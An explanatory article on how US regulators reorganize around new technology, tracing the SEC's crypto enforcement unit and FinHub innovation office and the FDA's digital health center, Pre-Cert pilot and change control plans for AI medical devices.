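# How Existing Regulators Reorganize to Handle a Disruptive Technology

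## What it means for a regulator to reorganize around a technology

A regulator is a public agency that a legislature creates to oversee a field such as medicines, aviation, banking or nuclear power. It licenses or inspects the firms in that field, writes detailed rules for them and penalizes those that break the rules. Many of today's regulators were organized decades ago around the products and firms of the time. When a new technology fits that structure badly, the legislature can pass a new law or create a new agency, but either can take years. In the meantime, the existing agency has to deal with the technology, and it often reorganizes by opening an office, gathering scattered experts into one team, or reassigning the power to decide certain cases.

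The Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for the US Congress, counts changes to functions, procedures and working relationships as reorganization, along with moves of units and people. These changes can take place within a single agency.

### How a regulator is built

An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, known as its statutory authority, and reorganizing cannot add to them. Congress also decides part of the agency's structure by writing some offices into law. It leaves much of the rest to the agency head, who can create offices by internal order and delegate powers to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025).

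Below the leadership sit the operating divisions, the permanent parts of the agency that do its work. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, has six divisions. One reviews what companies disclose to investors, for example, while another inspects brokers and investment advisers, and the Division of Enforcement investigates violations. The staff propose, and a commission of up to five appointed members gives final approval to new rules and enforcement actions, as GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) describes. (GAO is the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.)

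Decision rights are the authority inside an agency to approve, refuse, write a rule or open a case, as opposed to giving advice on any of these. They can move without any change to the organization chart. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Take it to the Top* describes an example at the SEC. In 2009 the commissioners gave the director of enforcement the power to open formal investigations, and the director shared it with a handful of senior officers. The agency withdrew it from those officers in 2017, and in March 2025 the commissioners voted 2–1 to take it back from the director as well. Enforcement staff have since needed the commissioners' approval to open a formal investigation. The law firm Cooley's *SEC approval needed for formal orders of investigation* (2025) explains that the change needed no public consultation because it concerned only the agency's internal organization.

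Budgets, pay rules and appointed leaders limit how an agency can reorganize. The SEC froze hiring in late 2023 because of its funding levels, more than a year before the President froze hiring across the government. Agencies generally cannot match private salaries for people with scarce technical skills, and ethics law can make the jobs even less attractive. For example, SEC staff whose core work concerns crypto assets may not own any. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the ruling probably applies to dozens of similar commissions, though not the Federal Reserve. Because an agency's leaders choose most of its structure, that structure now depends more directly on who won the last presidential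 election.

### Why a new technology strains the structure

A regulator's divisions specialize by type of firm or type of task, and a new technology tends to cut across both. For example, if a crypto token (a digital asset recorded on a shared ledger) counts as a security, the SEC's disclosure reviewers handle its sale to the public, the division for exchanges and brokers handles the platform that trades it, and a third division handles a fund that holds it. Deciding whether a token counts as a security is also a large problem, because the answer usually depends on a test that the Supreme Court laid down in 1946, long before crypto tokens existed.

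Skills are the other difficulty. GAO's *Financial Technology* (2023), an audit of five bank and consumer-finance regulators, found that 18 of 181 descriptions of policymaking and oversight jobs listed knowledge of financial technology, or fintech. In 15 of 16 focus groups, staff recalled situations in which more technical skill would have helped them. More than two thirds of those polled had learned what they knew on the job. This is evidence only that participants felt a shortage. The audit did not assess how much skill the agencies needed, and the 90 participants are not representative of all staff.

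### The forms a response can take

Agencies use a small stock of forms, under many names. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, and real offices often mix them.

| Form | Reports to | Decision rights | Cost to create or abolish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force: a temporary group from several divisions | The agency head or another senior official; members keep their own managers | None; it recommends | A memo starts it, and it ends when members return to their usual work |
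| Specialist unit: dedicated staff inside an operating division who handle cases | The head of that division | Whatever the division head delegates, within that division's work | Needs its own posts; closing it means reassigning people and open cases |
| Innovation office ("fintech hub" or "innovation hub" in finance): talks to firms, researches, advises colleagues | The agency head or a division head | Usually none | A small staff; a leader can open or close it by order |
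| Embedded experts: specialists spread through ordinary divisions | The ordinary managers | None as experts; the colleague with the case decides | Almost nothing to create; it fades as the people leave |
| Program office: coordinates work across divisions | A senior official above the divisions | Schedules and coordination; the divisions keep their decisions | Its own staff, plus time from every division involved |
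| Advisory committee: outside experts | The agency head | None; it advises | A charter and mostly public meetings; in the US the charter usually lapses after two years without renewal |
| New division | The agency head | Broad, by delegation | Posts, a budget and the transfer of staff and files; sometimes an act of Congress |

In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test a product on real customers under supervision and within limits. A sandbox is a scheme rather than a part of the organization, and several of these forms can run one.

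By 2023 the SEC was using at least three of the forms at once, according to GAO's *Financial Technology* (2023). (GAO's audit of bank regulators, published three months earlier, has the same main title.) The enforcement division had a specialist unit of about 50 people for crypto and cyber cases. Three other divisions had no such unit and instead named eight, ten and three of their staff as experts for colleagues to consult. The SEC also had an innovation office, the Strategic Hub for Innovation and Financial Technology (FinHub), with a director, seven staff and 22 delegates from around the agency. FinHub commented on draft rules and on firms' requests for guidance, but the divisions wrote the rules and answered the requests.

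FinHub began in 2018 inside the disclosure division and became a stand-alone office in December 2020. GAO found that it kept largely the same structure and activities afterwards. A better reporting line can help an office get its views heard, but it does not give the office authority to make decisions.

Some forms of office are easier to abolish than others, mostly for legal reasons. An agency can close an office by internal order if the office rests only on such an order, but an office that Congress has written into law has much stronger protection. When the Nixon administration tried to dismantle the Office of Economic Opportunity in 1973, a federal court stopped it because Congress had created the agency and had not agreed to end it. Congress can also tie money to a named office, and the executive branch then generally cannot spend that money through another one. An office without a statute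 can still be powerful while it lasts. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board had no statute behind it, yet a federal appeals court accepted that the Secretary could create it and authorize it to make final decisions in whistleblower cases. The weakness of many innovation offices is therefore often a choice by the agency's leaders, who could have delegated more authority to them.

### One loan app in two agencies

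Suppose a start-up lends money through a phone app. Its model uses rent, utility bills and several thousand smaller signals to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay, and its engineers cannot fully explain any single refusal. US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons. The start-up produces these reasons with a second, simpler program that approximates the model. An imaginary consumer-finance agency has to decide whether they satisfy the law, and the start-up's business depends on the decision.

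If the agency has an innovation office, that office may influence every step of the founders' dealings with the agency, but it makes none of the decisions. The founders fill in a web form and get a meeting with its staff, who may understand the model better than anyone else at the agency. The staff explain how they read the law, but add that they are not giving legal advice and cannot speak for the agency. (FinHub's staff gave this kind of warning at their meetings.) Founders who want something firmer can request a no-action letter, in which agency staff state that they do not intend to recommend enforcement against a firm that operates as it has described. The request goes to the division in charge of lending rules, where a lawyer drafts an answer. The innovation office comments on the draft, but the lawyer can ignore the comment, and the division's director signs or declines. A year later,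 an examiner from the supervision division inspects the start-up and forms a separate view of the list.

If the same experts work in a specialist unit inside the supervision division, the people who understand the model also have the power to decide. They receive the start-up's file when it arrives, ask for the model, and run invented applicants through it. They then compare the stated reasons with the changes that actually turn a refusal into an approval. The head of the unit signs the findings under power delegated by the division's director, and the start-up has to fix the problems they list.

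Their authority is still limited to their own division's work, so they can tell this lender that its list is inadequate, but they cannot rewrite the rule for all lenders or take anyone to court. The outcome also depends heavily on who sorts the files. If a large bank buys the same software and an ordinary inspection team handles its file, the two lenders may well get opposite answers.

An agency with embedded experts would leave the decision with the ordinary examiner, who would first consult a knowledgeable colleague. That avoids the sorting problem but depends on the examiner reaching the right colleague. In four of GAO's six SEC focus groups, staff said internal experts were sometimes too busy to answer promptly, or that it was hard to know whom to ask.

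In *Institutional Arrangements for Fintech Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund note, Bains and Wu (2023) nevertheless mostly favor embedding. They think a regulator should strengthen its ordinary supervision first, because a new office on top of weak supervision is unlikely to fix the weakness and could make it worse. They also worry that separate teams drift away from the colleagues they are meant to serve. Data scientists at regulators around the world, for instance, have built clever tools that front-line inspectors never used. Bains and Wu see a case for a hub where a technology is growing fast and the agency understands it poorly. Their advice draws on the experience of many regulators, but not on any comparison of measured results.

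### Four tests, and why they are hard to apply

A reorganization is an effective adaptation if the agency makes competent, timely decisions, catches serious harms, and keeps its expertise, and if the new arrangement survives a change of leadership. These criteria are harder to measure than they sound.

The measured speed of a review depends on when the clock starts, so an agency that sends back many applications as incomplete can look fast. Competence becomes clear only later, if at all, and a quick approval may be either a skilled decision or a careless one.

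Harms are hard to measure because the ones that matter most are rare and nobody records the ones that an agency prevented. Counting cases does not help much. The SEC had brought more than 130 crypto-related enforcement actions by September 2023, but it could have reached that total whether it caught most of the fraud or only a small part of it.

Regulators can count their experts, but headcounts don't show what those people know, and the five bank and consumer-finance regulators had not systematically collected data on their staff's technical skills. An agency's expertise can also change very fast. In 2023 SEC officials told GAO that keeping crypto specialists was not a problem, since no division had lost more than three. In fiscal year 2025 about 18 percent of the agency's staff left, most of them with a voluntary departure incentive. Of the 61 employees GAO interviewed that spring, 33 said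 that departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specific expertise with them.

It is easy to see whether an office has survived, but it takes years, and an office can last because it is useful or because nobody has bothered to close it. Disappearance is just as ambiguous. In 2025 the SEC folded FinHub's functions into other parts of the agency. Bains and Wu treat absorption into ordinary supervision as the ideal end for this kind of work once a technology has become mainstream, but a quiet abolition looks the same from outside. Telling them apart requires finding out whether the experts are still there and whether anyone consults them.

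Researchers have found little evidence of what regulators' new approaches achieve. *Regulator Approaches to Facilitate, Support and Enable Innovation* (Armstrong, Bárd and Engström, 2020), a study for the British government, drew on 35 interviews and over 100 examples from more than 30 countries but could not build a strong evidence base on impact. The available evidence was mostly anecdotes or proxy numbers, such as how many firms had joined a scheme. Regulators had recorded little, and most of the schemes were less than five years old. The study did find good evidence that such schemes helped firms attract investment and reach the market sooner, but we can infer very little from that about whether the agencies caught harms or kept their experts.

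### The outside reviewers

Most of what the public knows about the inner workings of American regulators comes from three kinds of reviewer, none of which can order an agency to change. GAO works for Congress. It reviews an agency when a committee asks, as the House financial services committee did for both fintech audits, or when a statute requires regular reviews, such as the one of the SEC's personnel management every three years. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they oversee, but the law protects their independence, and they report to Congress as well as to the agency head. They investigate waste and misconduct, and each year they list the agency's main management problems. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body, assemble committees of outside scientists, often under contract to the agency itself. Of the three, these committees are best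 able to judge whether an agency's technical reasoning is sound.

A GAO audit compares what an agency does with a written standard of good management. The auditors read documents, interview officials, meet with small groups of staff, and recommend changes where the agency falls short. This works well for establishing facts that an agency might prefer to leave vague, such as when an office opened, how many people it has, who signs its letters, and whether it has goals. The auditors usually do not try to determine whether the agency's decisions were right, and their methods are much less suited to that.

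GAO's audit of FinHub, for example, found that the office had no performance goals or written procedures, and recommended both. These findings concern management and don't show whether FinHub did its job well. Staff in all six focus groups valued its expertise, but three of the nine outside organizations that GAO interviewed thought it had become less collaborative. The focus groups had 32 members in total, from an agency of about 4,900, and GAO warns against generalizing from them.

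Audits also become outdated. By March 2026 the SEC had addressed all 11 recommendations from GAO's four earlier reviews of its personnel management, but that work did not prevent the staff departures of 2025, which followed orders from the President.

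## The Securities and Exchange Commission and crypto assets

The SEC set out its position on crypto assets in July 2017, in a report on The DAO, an investment group that had sold tokens to the public a year earlier. The report concluded that the tokens were securities, which meant the SEC could police their sale. Congress had written no law for crypto, so the agency handled it within its existing structure. The Division of Enforcement built a specialist unit whose lawyers could investigate firms and recommend charges. FinHub, the innovation office, met with firms and advised other SEC staff.

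| Date | Enforcement unit | FinHub |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The division creates the Cyber Unit | |
| 2018 | | Opens inside the Division of Corporation Finance, which reviews companies' disclosures |
| December 2020 | | Becomes a stand-alone office |
| 2022 | Gains 20 posts, for a total of about 50, and becomes the Crypto Assets and Cyber Unit | |
| 2023 | | Has a director, seven staff and 22 delegates from other divisions |
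| February 2025 | Gives way to the Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, with about 30 people | |
| May 2025 | | A new chairman asks Congress for approval to disband it |

The 2025 unit differs from its predecessor in focus as well as size. The SEC's announcement of the unit (2025) lists seven priorities, one of which concerns crypto. The others include hacking for inside information, takeovers of retail brokerage accounts and fraud that uses artificial intelligence. The crypto priority covers only fraud and does not mention trading platforms that fail to register with the SEC, which were the subject of the agency's most prominent crypto cases of 2023.

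### The 2023 audit

GAO examined the SEC's crypto expertise between February and December 2023. It held six focus groups with 32 SEC employees, all below management level. Five groups each drew from a single division, and the sixth consisted of three in-house crypto experts from three divisions. Two analysts separately identified themes in the transcripts, then resolved their differences. They reported themes that came up in at least three groups. GAO also interviewed nine outside organizations: five from the fintech or securities industry, one representing investors, and three regulators or regulators' associations, including New York's financial services department, which has its own regime for virtual currency.

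In five of the six groups, employees thought they generally had the skills they needed, though no one tested them. Five of the nine outside organizations agreed that FinHub and other staff had fintech expertise, while three industry associations had doubts, partly because of the SEC's lower pay.

The SEC counted about 116 people who worked mainly on crypto or served as experts for colleagues, a little over 2 percent of its staff. Enforcement had a crypto unit, three other divisions had named experts, and Corporation Finance and the Division of Examinations had both. Corporation Finance opened an Office of Crypto Assets in 2022 to review filings from crypto companies and had nine experts elsewhere in the division. Examinations had two experts and had recently formed a specialized team.

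These choices left the SEC better equipped to bring crypto cases than to write crypto rules. Of the 40 positions requiring crypto skills that it advertised between 2019 and 2023, 18 were in Enforcement and eight were in the three divisions that write rules. One of those three, Trading and Markets, which oversees exchanges and brokers, did have some crypto experience. It estimated that about 18 percent of its staff had worked on crypto policy at some point since 2018, but it considered only three people experts.

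The ban on crypto specialists owning crypto assets was another constraint. It is justified because an official who held a token could profit from a decision about it. But employees in four of the six groups thought the ban made it harder to understand how the market works in practice or to assign people to the work, and the SEC's own personnel reviews found that it put off job candidates.

The auditors mainly criticized the SEC's planning. The agency's workforce strategy covered fiscal years 2019 to 2022 and had no successor, which officials blamed on the pandemic and competing priorities. Its 2018 survey of staff skills was organized by occupation, such as attorney or accountant, and didn't ask about crypto. FinHub recorded receiving 257 outside inquiries in fiscal 2023 and commenting on six draft rules and six requests for interpretive letters in fiscal 2022, but it had no goals to compare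 these numbers with. Because there were no written procedures, the SEC's risk office had to rely on what the staff told it when it checked one of FinHub's two internal controls.

The SEC accepted all three recommendations and had carried them out by July 2024, according to GAO's follow-up. It adopted a workforce strategy for 2024 to 2026, and FinHub wrote down its procedures and set goals, which included giving about five training presentations a year and logging within 10 days any technical help it gave colleagues. These goals were a modest improvement, since an office could meet both and still give bad advice. They also had little time to take effect, because ten months later the SEC's new chairman asked Congress to let the agency close FinHub.

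### The argument over FinHub

Paul Atkins became chairman in April 2025 after several years of helping the digital asset industry develop best practices. In *Testimony Before the United States House Appropriations Subcommittee on Financial Services* (2025), he argued that the SEC had needed a central effort in 2018 to build its understanding of new technology, but no longer did. He said innovation should be "ingrained into the culture SEC-wide", which a relatively small office could not achieve. Coinlive reported that, in a speech that month, he also said that many people saw FinHub as an enforcement tool, that it was too small to work efficiently, and that its staff's expertise would be more useful in other divisions.

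The audit gives some support to the complaint about enforcement. Two industry representatives told the auditors that their members no longer saw a benefit in meeting FinHub and feared that a meeting could draw the Division of Enforcement's attention to their activities. The fear was reasonable, because FinHub's duties included advising on investigations, and its director, Valerie Szczepanik, had worked in the enforcement division. But the number of outside inquiries changed little, from 277 in fiscal 2021 to 243 and then 257. Most firms may not have shared the fear, or they may have had nowhere better to ask.

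The argument about size is less convincing, since an office that is too small can be enlarged. Moving FinHub's experts into the divisions would not have changed much either, because most of the SEC's 116 crypto experts already worked there and only six worked at FinHub. The agency stood to lose FinHub's work as a central point of contact. FinHub's web form sent each firm's question to the right division, and FinHub led a working group in which quantitative specialists from across the agency shared methods. It also ran courses for SEC staff, and its sessions on decentralized finance (financial services that run on shared software without a bank or broker) each drew more than 300 people.

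Some members of Congress wanted to protect the office. Representative Frank Lucas introduced a bill on June 3, 2025 to write FinHub into law, along with LabCFTC, its counterpart at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets. InvestmentNews' *Congress pushes to make fintech oversight offices permanent at SEC, CFTC* (2025) reported the proposal. On the same day, Atkins appeared before a Senate subcommittee and repeated the case for closing FinHub. The bill as introduced would have required FinHub to help businesses understand the SEC's rules and to report each year on its contacts with them, with the reports going to Congress. This accountability is an advantage of a dedicated office, because Congress can ask how many firms the office met and whether it hit its targets, whereas an agency-wide culture of innovation has no director or staff of its own to question.

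The SEC closed FinHub. No statute protected the office, but the agency still needed Congress to approve the transfer of FinHub's money, according to the National Law Review. The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), which Atkins submitted on May 30, shows FinHub with eight full-time positions in fiscal 2024 and none in 2025 or 2026. By August 1 Szczepanik had a different job. The staffing tables count people by division, not skill, so they do not show where FinHub's other staff went or how many of the 116 specialists remained. It is therefore unclear whether the SEC absorbed FinHub or abolished it.

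The same budget request still listed Crypto Assets among the nine industry offices that review company filings. That office had regular work because companies must file disclosures and SEC staff have to read them. FinHub gave advice that people could do without, so closing it interrupted no required work.

Atkins also relied on the Crypto Task Force, which Peirce leads. Mark Uyeda, then the acting chairman, and Commissioner Hester Peirce had set it up in early 2025. By late May it had held four public roundtables on questions such as when a token is a security and how firms should hold crypto for customers. Atkins praised it for overcoming "policymaking silos". FinHub had also been meant to bring the divisions together, and the task force had no more formal authority to make rules than FinHub did. Its advantage was that a sitting commissioner, who votes on every rule, led it, and the chairman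 supported its goals. In February 2026 Atkins (2026) told a House committee that the staff had provided more clarity in a year under the task force than in the previous decade. He was judging a program he supported, but his claim fits what industry had been asking for.

### What the enforcement cases achieved

The SEC had brought more than 130 crypto cases by September 2023, but that total covers the whole agency, so the unit's share is unclear. The most ambitious cases came between April and June of that year, when the SEC sued the trading platforms Bittrex, Binance and Coinbase. It alleged that each combined the roles of exchange, broker and clearing agency, which securities markets normally keep separate, without registering for any of them.

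If the purpose was to bring the industry under the ordinary rules, the results were limited. GAO found that by June 2023 nine firms had registered their tokens or used a formal exemption, five of them as part of settling charges. An industry tally at the time counted around 8,000 coins, tokens and projects worldwide. Many of those were not securities or had no American buyers, so the true gap was smaller than the difference between the two figures. Still, no platform that traded crypto securities had registered as a national exchange by October 2023.

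Both sides could cite these figures. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, held that most crypto assets were securities and that the agency had "spoken with a pretty clear voice" through its 2017 report and its cases. On that view, firms understood the law and chose to ignore it. The industry called the approach regulation by enforcement and complained that the agency was making policy through lawsuits, so firms learned what a rule was when the SEC sued someone for breaking it. FinHub's 2019 guidance on when a token is a security illustrates the problem. One industry member told the auditors that it helped, and another found it useless because it listed many factors without ranking them.

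The evidence gives some support to both views. Regulators don't need special rules to act against fraud, which caused many buyers of crypto assets heavy losses. But a platform that wanted to register had difficulty doing so, because the existing forms assumed that separate firms performed the functions it combined. Gensler responded by asking staff to work with platforms on registering each function, which could have meant splitting a platform into several companies.

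The SEC abandoned this approach in 2025. Atkins told Congress that the agency would make policy by proposing rules for public comment and would use enforcement against violations of established obligations, particularly fraud. House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) listed the cases that the SEC had dropped or paused, including those against Coinbase, Binance and the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun, and said that some defendants had announced the end of their cases before the commissioners voted on it. In *Demolition by Design*, written testimony for a Senate hearing, John Reed Stark (2026) accused the agency of abandoning investor protection in the name of innovation. Stark, a committed critic of the new policy, once ran the SEC's Office of Internet Enforcement, an earlier specialist office. The Coinbase and Binance cases ended without final judgments on whether the enforcement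 unit had read the law correctly.

### The new chairman and the new structure

The reorganization and the change of leadership came within weeks of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Most of the evidence suggests that leadership mattered more.

The slowdown was much wider than crypto. Covington's *SEC Focused on Fraud as Actions Markedly Declined in 2025* (2025) counts 313 stand-alone SEC enforcement actions in fiscal 2025, the fewest in ten years. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that actions fell again in fiscal 2026, to 348, which is higher than 313 only because the two firms count differently. The decline spanned a division of more than 1,000 people, so replacing one unit of 50 cannot explain it.

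The timing also points to leadership as a cause. According to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026), the agency filed 58 percent of that year's actions before the inauguration on January 20, 2025. The fiscal year had begun on October 1, so those cases came in less than a third of the year, at about three times the pace of the remaining months. The outgoing leadership probably widened that gap by hurrying to finish its cases, so the agency's willingness to bring cases fell less than threefold.

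Staff losses are the main rival explanation. Full-time positions in Enforcement fell from 1,424 in fiscal 2024 to a planned 1,178 in fiscal 2026, a drop of 17 percent, in line with the agency as a whole. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* also describes a significant restructuring of the regional offices. White & Case's *SEC FY 2025 Review* adds that senior posts stayed vacant, that staff had trouble getting the commissioners to approve novel cases, and that the government shut down for 43 days. The shutdown began after fiscal 2025 had ended, so it could have affected only the next year's count. The departures surely reduced output, and Covington agrees, but adds that they are only part of the explanation. The cut to the crypto unit, from about 50 people to about 30, was much deeper than the division's and was a decision about priorities, which Uyeda presented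 as a way to use enforcement resources judiciously.

Some outside organizations found FinHub less collaborative over the years. Its structure had hardly changed, so that cannot explain the shift. A new chairman could explain it, but so could the growing number of lawsuits, which made any conversation with the agency riskier for a firm.

The new leaders were not opposed to specialist units, and the Enforcement Division's structure changed with enforcement priorities. In August 2026 the SEC created a unit for financial reporting and accounting fraud (Cohn, 2026, *SEC creates accounting unit in Enforcement*). Meanwhile, the unit for foreign bribery cases disappeared from the division's list of specialized units. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025) notes that the unit's leaders had retired and that the President had temporarily suspended enforcement of the bribery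 law.

The SEC's structure affected how easily its crypto policy could be undone. The agency had put its experts mostly where they could bring cases, so much of its crypto policy consisted of lawsuits. A new commission can drop a lawsuit with a vote. To repeal a finished rule, it would normally have to publish a proposal, take public comments and defend its reasons in court. If Gensler's SEC had put more of its new posts into the rule-writing divisions and finished a rule for trading platforms, its policy would probably have taken longer to undo. But the rule might have been worse policy or been struck down in court, and platforms would have gone on operating during the years it took to write. The guidance that staff have issued since 2025 is also easy to withdraw, which may be one reason Atkins has urged Congress to pass the CLARITY Act, a bill that would put a federal framework for crypto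 markets into law.

### The AI task force

On August 1, 2025 the SEC named Szczepanik its chief AI officer and put her in charge of a new AI Task Force. According to the SEC's announcement (2025), the task force is meant to bring AI tools into the agency's own work, manage them responsibly, and "centralize" these efforts across the divisions, although Atkins repeated the phrase about ingraining innovation into the culture in the same announcement. The two ideas may be compatible, since a task force is easier to close than an office, but the agency had again decided that a new technology needed a central team.

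The person who knew most about FinHub's work therefore stayed at the SEC, but in a different role. FinHub had covered AI as well as crypto, and firms could ask it how securities law applied to their products, but the task force works on software for the SEC's own staff. Misuse of AI by the firms and people the agency regulates falls partly to the Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose roughly 30 people handle AI-enabled fraud along with hacking, brokerage account takeovers and crypto.

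## The Food and Drug Administration and digital health

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States through its Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which handles everything from tongue depressors to pacemakers. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, so the FDA had clear power over a program that looks for tumors in a scan, whereas the SEC was unsure of its power over crypto tokens. The FDA's difficulty was that its review procedure is built for products that change little after the agency's decision.

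The FDA's procedure for reviewing medical devices before sale dates from 1976, and devices now reach the market by three main routes. Most use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no such equivalent. Later 510(k) devices can use a De Novo device as their comparison. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the company must present its own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

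All three routes end in a decision about one version of the device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a company that later needs to change the device generally has to file again. This is a mild burden for the maker of a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years. But a software team may want to release a fix every few weeks, and retraining an AI model on new scans can change how it behaves on any patient. The FDA has taken a median of 134 days to review a 510(k) application for an AI device, so a company that filed for each update in turn could finish fewer than three a year. The company therefore has good reason to combine its changes into one large submission, and until then patients keep using a version with known weaknesses.

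### From a small team to a center

The device center began with a small digital health unit. In May 2017, Brennan (2017) reported in *FDA to Create Digital Health Unit* that it would sit in the office of the center's director and work on artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and telemedicine, among other topics. Bakul Patel, who led the agency's digital health work, hoped to develop review routes designed for software. The money came from the fees that device companies pay the FDA in return for commitments on review speed. According to Health Data Management's *FDA to create centralized digital health unit*, the funding started on October 1, 2017, and Patel said that existing staff would not be reassigned to the unit.

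The same year, the FDA published its Digital Health Innovation Action Plan, in which it promised to rethink its approach to these products. It also announced the Pre-Cert pilot there, an attempt to assess software companies instead of each of their products. The agency then proposed a larger center in its budget request for fiscal 2019. Patel explained the idea at an April 2019 conference, which Mulero (2019) covered in *Digital Health*. Patel was less interested in centralizing resources than in "connecting the dots" among the FDA's separate centers for drugs, devices and other products, some of which had less experience with digital health.

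The Digital Health Center of Excellence opened on September 22, 2020, with Patel in charge (Gowda, 2020). The FDA described it as a pool of specialists from around the agency. It advertised for software engineers, machine-learning engineers, security researchers and product managers. It also trained other staff, drafted policy and coordinated the committee that set the device center's digital health agenda. In *About the Digital Health Center of Excellence*, the FDA states that the Center of Excellence "is not responsible for making marketing authorization decisions".

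By August 2023 the digital health center had a formal place on the FDA's organization chart and three divisions, for policy, technology assessment and outreach (*Staff Manual Guide 1251.26a*, 2023). The health secretary had approved the arrangement, which placed the digital health center inside the device center's Office of Strategic Partnerships and Technology Innovation, one level further from the director than the 2017 unit. The manual lists the digital health center's tasks as leading strategy, representing the agency and supplying expertise. They do not include product review, despite the name of the technology assessment division.

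The FDA also has a Digital Health Advisory Committee of outside experts, which advises the agency but cannot clear products either. Its November 2025 meeting, on mental health devices that use generative AI, included Jessica Paulsen, who was running the digital health center, and David McMullen, who directed the office that reviews neurological and physical medicine devices. McMullen's office could decide whether to allow a therapy chatbot onto the market, while Paulsen's staff and the committee could only advise.

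### Pre-Cert: assessing the company in place of the product

Much of the paperwork in a software submission describes how the company writes, tests and repairs its code, and those practices are similar for all of its products. The FDA reasoned that it could check them once instead of repeating the work for every device. Its plan had these steps:

1. FDA staff would carry out an "excellence appraisal" of the company, looking at matters such as product quality, patient safety and cybersecurity.
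2. A company that passed would get a shorter review of each product, and the FDA hoped that some low-risk products would need no review at all.
3. After a product went on sale, the company would monitor how it performed, and the FDA would use the data to check that the company still deserved its status.

The pilot began in July 2017 with nine companies. In its closing report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA explained that it was limited to nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or firms the same questions.

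In the first of two tests of the plan, FDA staff went back to software submissions the agency had already reviewed and replaced some of the usual documents with a summary of an appraisal. Reviewers could work with either a one-line statement that the company had passed or a full report. A summary of medium length raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. This was partly a problem of organization, because the people who had visited the companies knew what the summary meant but the reviewers who had to make the decision did not.

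For the second test, volunteers submitted new products through the De Novo route. Staff assembled a mock application from the appraisal and a shortened review, and compared it with the ordinary review of the same product. The FDA based its actual decision on the ordinary review alone. The test had few suitable products because only nine companies were taking part and each product had to be a new kind of device.

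The statute also limited the pilot. When the FDA classifies a De Novo device, it can attach conditions known as special controls, which apply to every later device that claims to be equivalent, whoever makes it. Any special controls the FDA wrote for the pilot would therefore have bound companies that had never joined. The agency also could not make the nine participants hand over information that the law did not already require. They volunteered a great deal, but each kept its records differently, and the FDA struggled to turn them into a repeatable method.

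The agency ended the pilot in September 2022. It concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing authority and that a new system for software would need legislation and could supplement the established routes without replacing them.

The legal explanation is sound but incomplete. The FDA had collected 250 performance indicators and measures, in categories such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawals of a faulty update). But it deliberately began the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions. It also found that an appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. A company with excellent engineers can still sell an algorithm that misses tumors in patients unlike those in its training data. Even if Congress had removed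 the legal obstacles, the FDA would still have needed a better appraisal and would still have had to review many individual products.

One outside lawyer told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the agency also wanted more power to demand data on devices already in use. That would fit the third step of the plan, on which the pilot had produced the least evidence.

### Change control plans

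In 2019, while Pre-Cert was still running, the FDA proposed a narrower way to handle updates, called a predetermined change control plan. When a company first applies to sell a device, it tells the FDA what changes it plans to make later. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, three months after the agency closed Pre-Cert.

The plan describes the specific changes the company expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and the likely effect on safety and performance. The FDA reviews it together with the device. Once the agency has authorized both, the company can make a listed change, run the promised tests and release the new version without filing again. A change outside the plan still needs a new submission. The agency's August 2025 guidance applies this system to all three routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

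*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The update was made under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original device. The retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly rules out). The developers had to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, so that data used to develop the model could not inflate its test results. They also had to check that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

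Change control plans avoided most of the problems that had stopped Pre-Cert. The FDA's ordinary reviewers still judge a particular product and make the decision, so they do not have to trust someone else's appraisal. The FDA did not need a new office to run the system, and the statute now clearly allows it to authorize a change in advance. The FDA has agreed on common principles for these plans with Canada's medicines regulator and with Britain's, which runs its own scheme for AI devices.

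Most companies have not used these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* identified 168 AI devices authorized in 2024, of which 28, or 17 percent, had a plan. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a consultancy, gives 30 of 295 for 2025, or 10 percent. The two counts use different lists of devices, so they do not show that use has fallen. In a study reported by RAPS, Patryk Dabek and colleagues looked at devices from 2023 to 2025 and called the low use a "missed opportunity".

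The extra work a plan requires may explain some of the reluctance. In the second quarter of 2026, 12 authorizations referred to a plan, and 11 of them went through the full version of the 510(k) process, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. A company has to do the extra work before it has sold anything, and many makers of AI devices may not intend to retrain them often enough to make it worthwhile.

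### The record on AI devices

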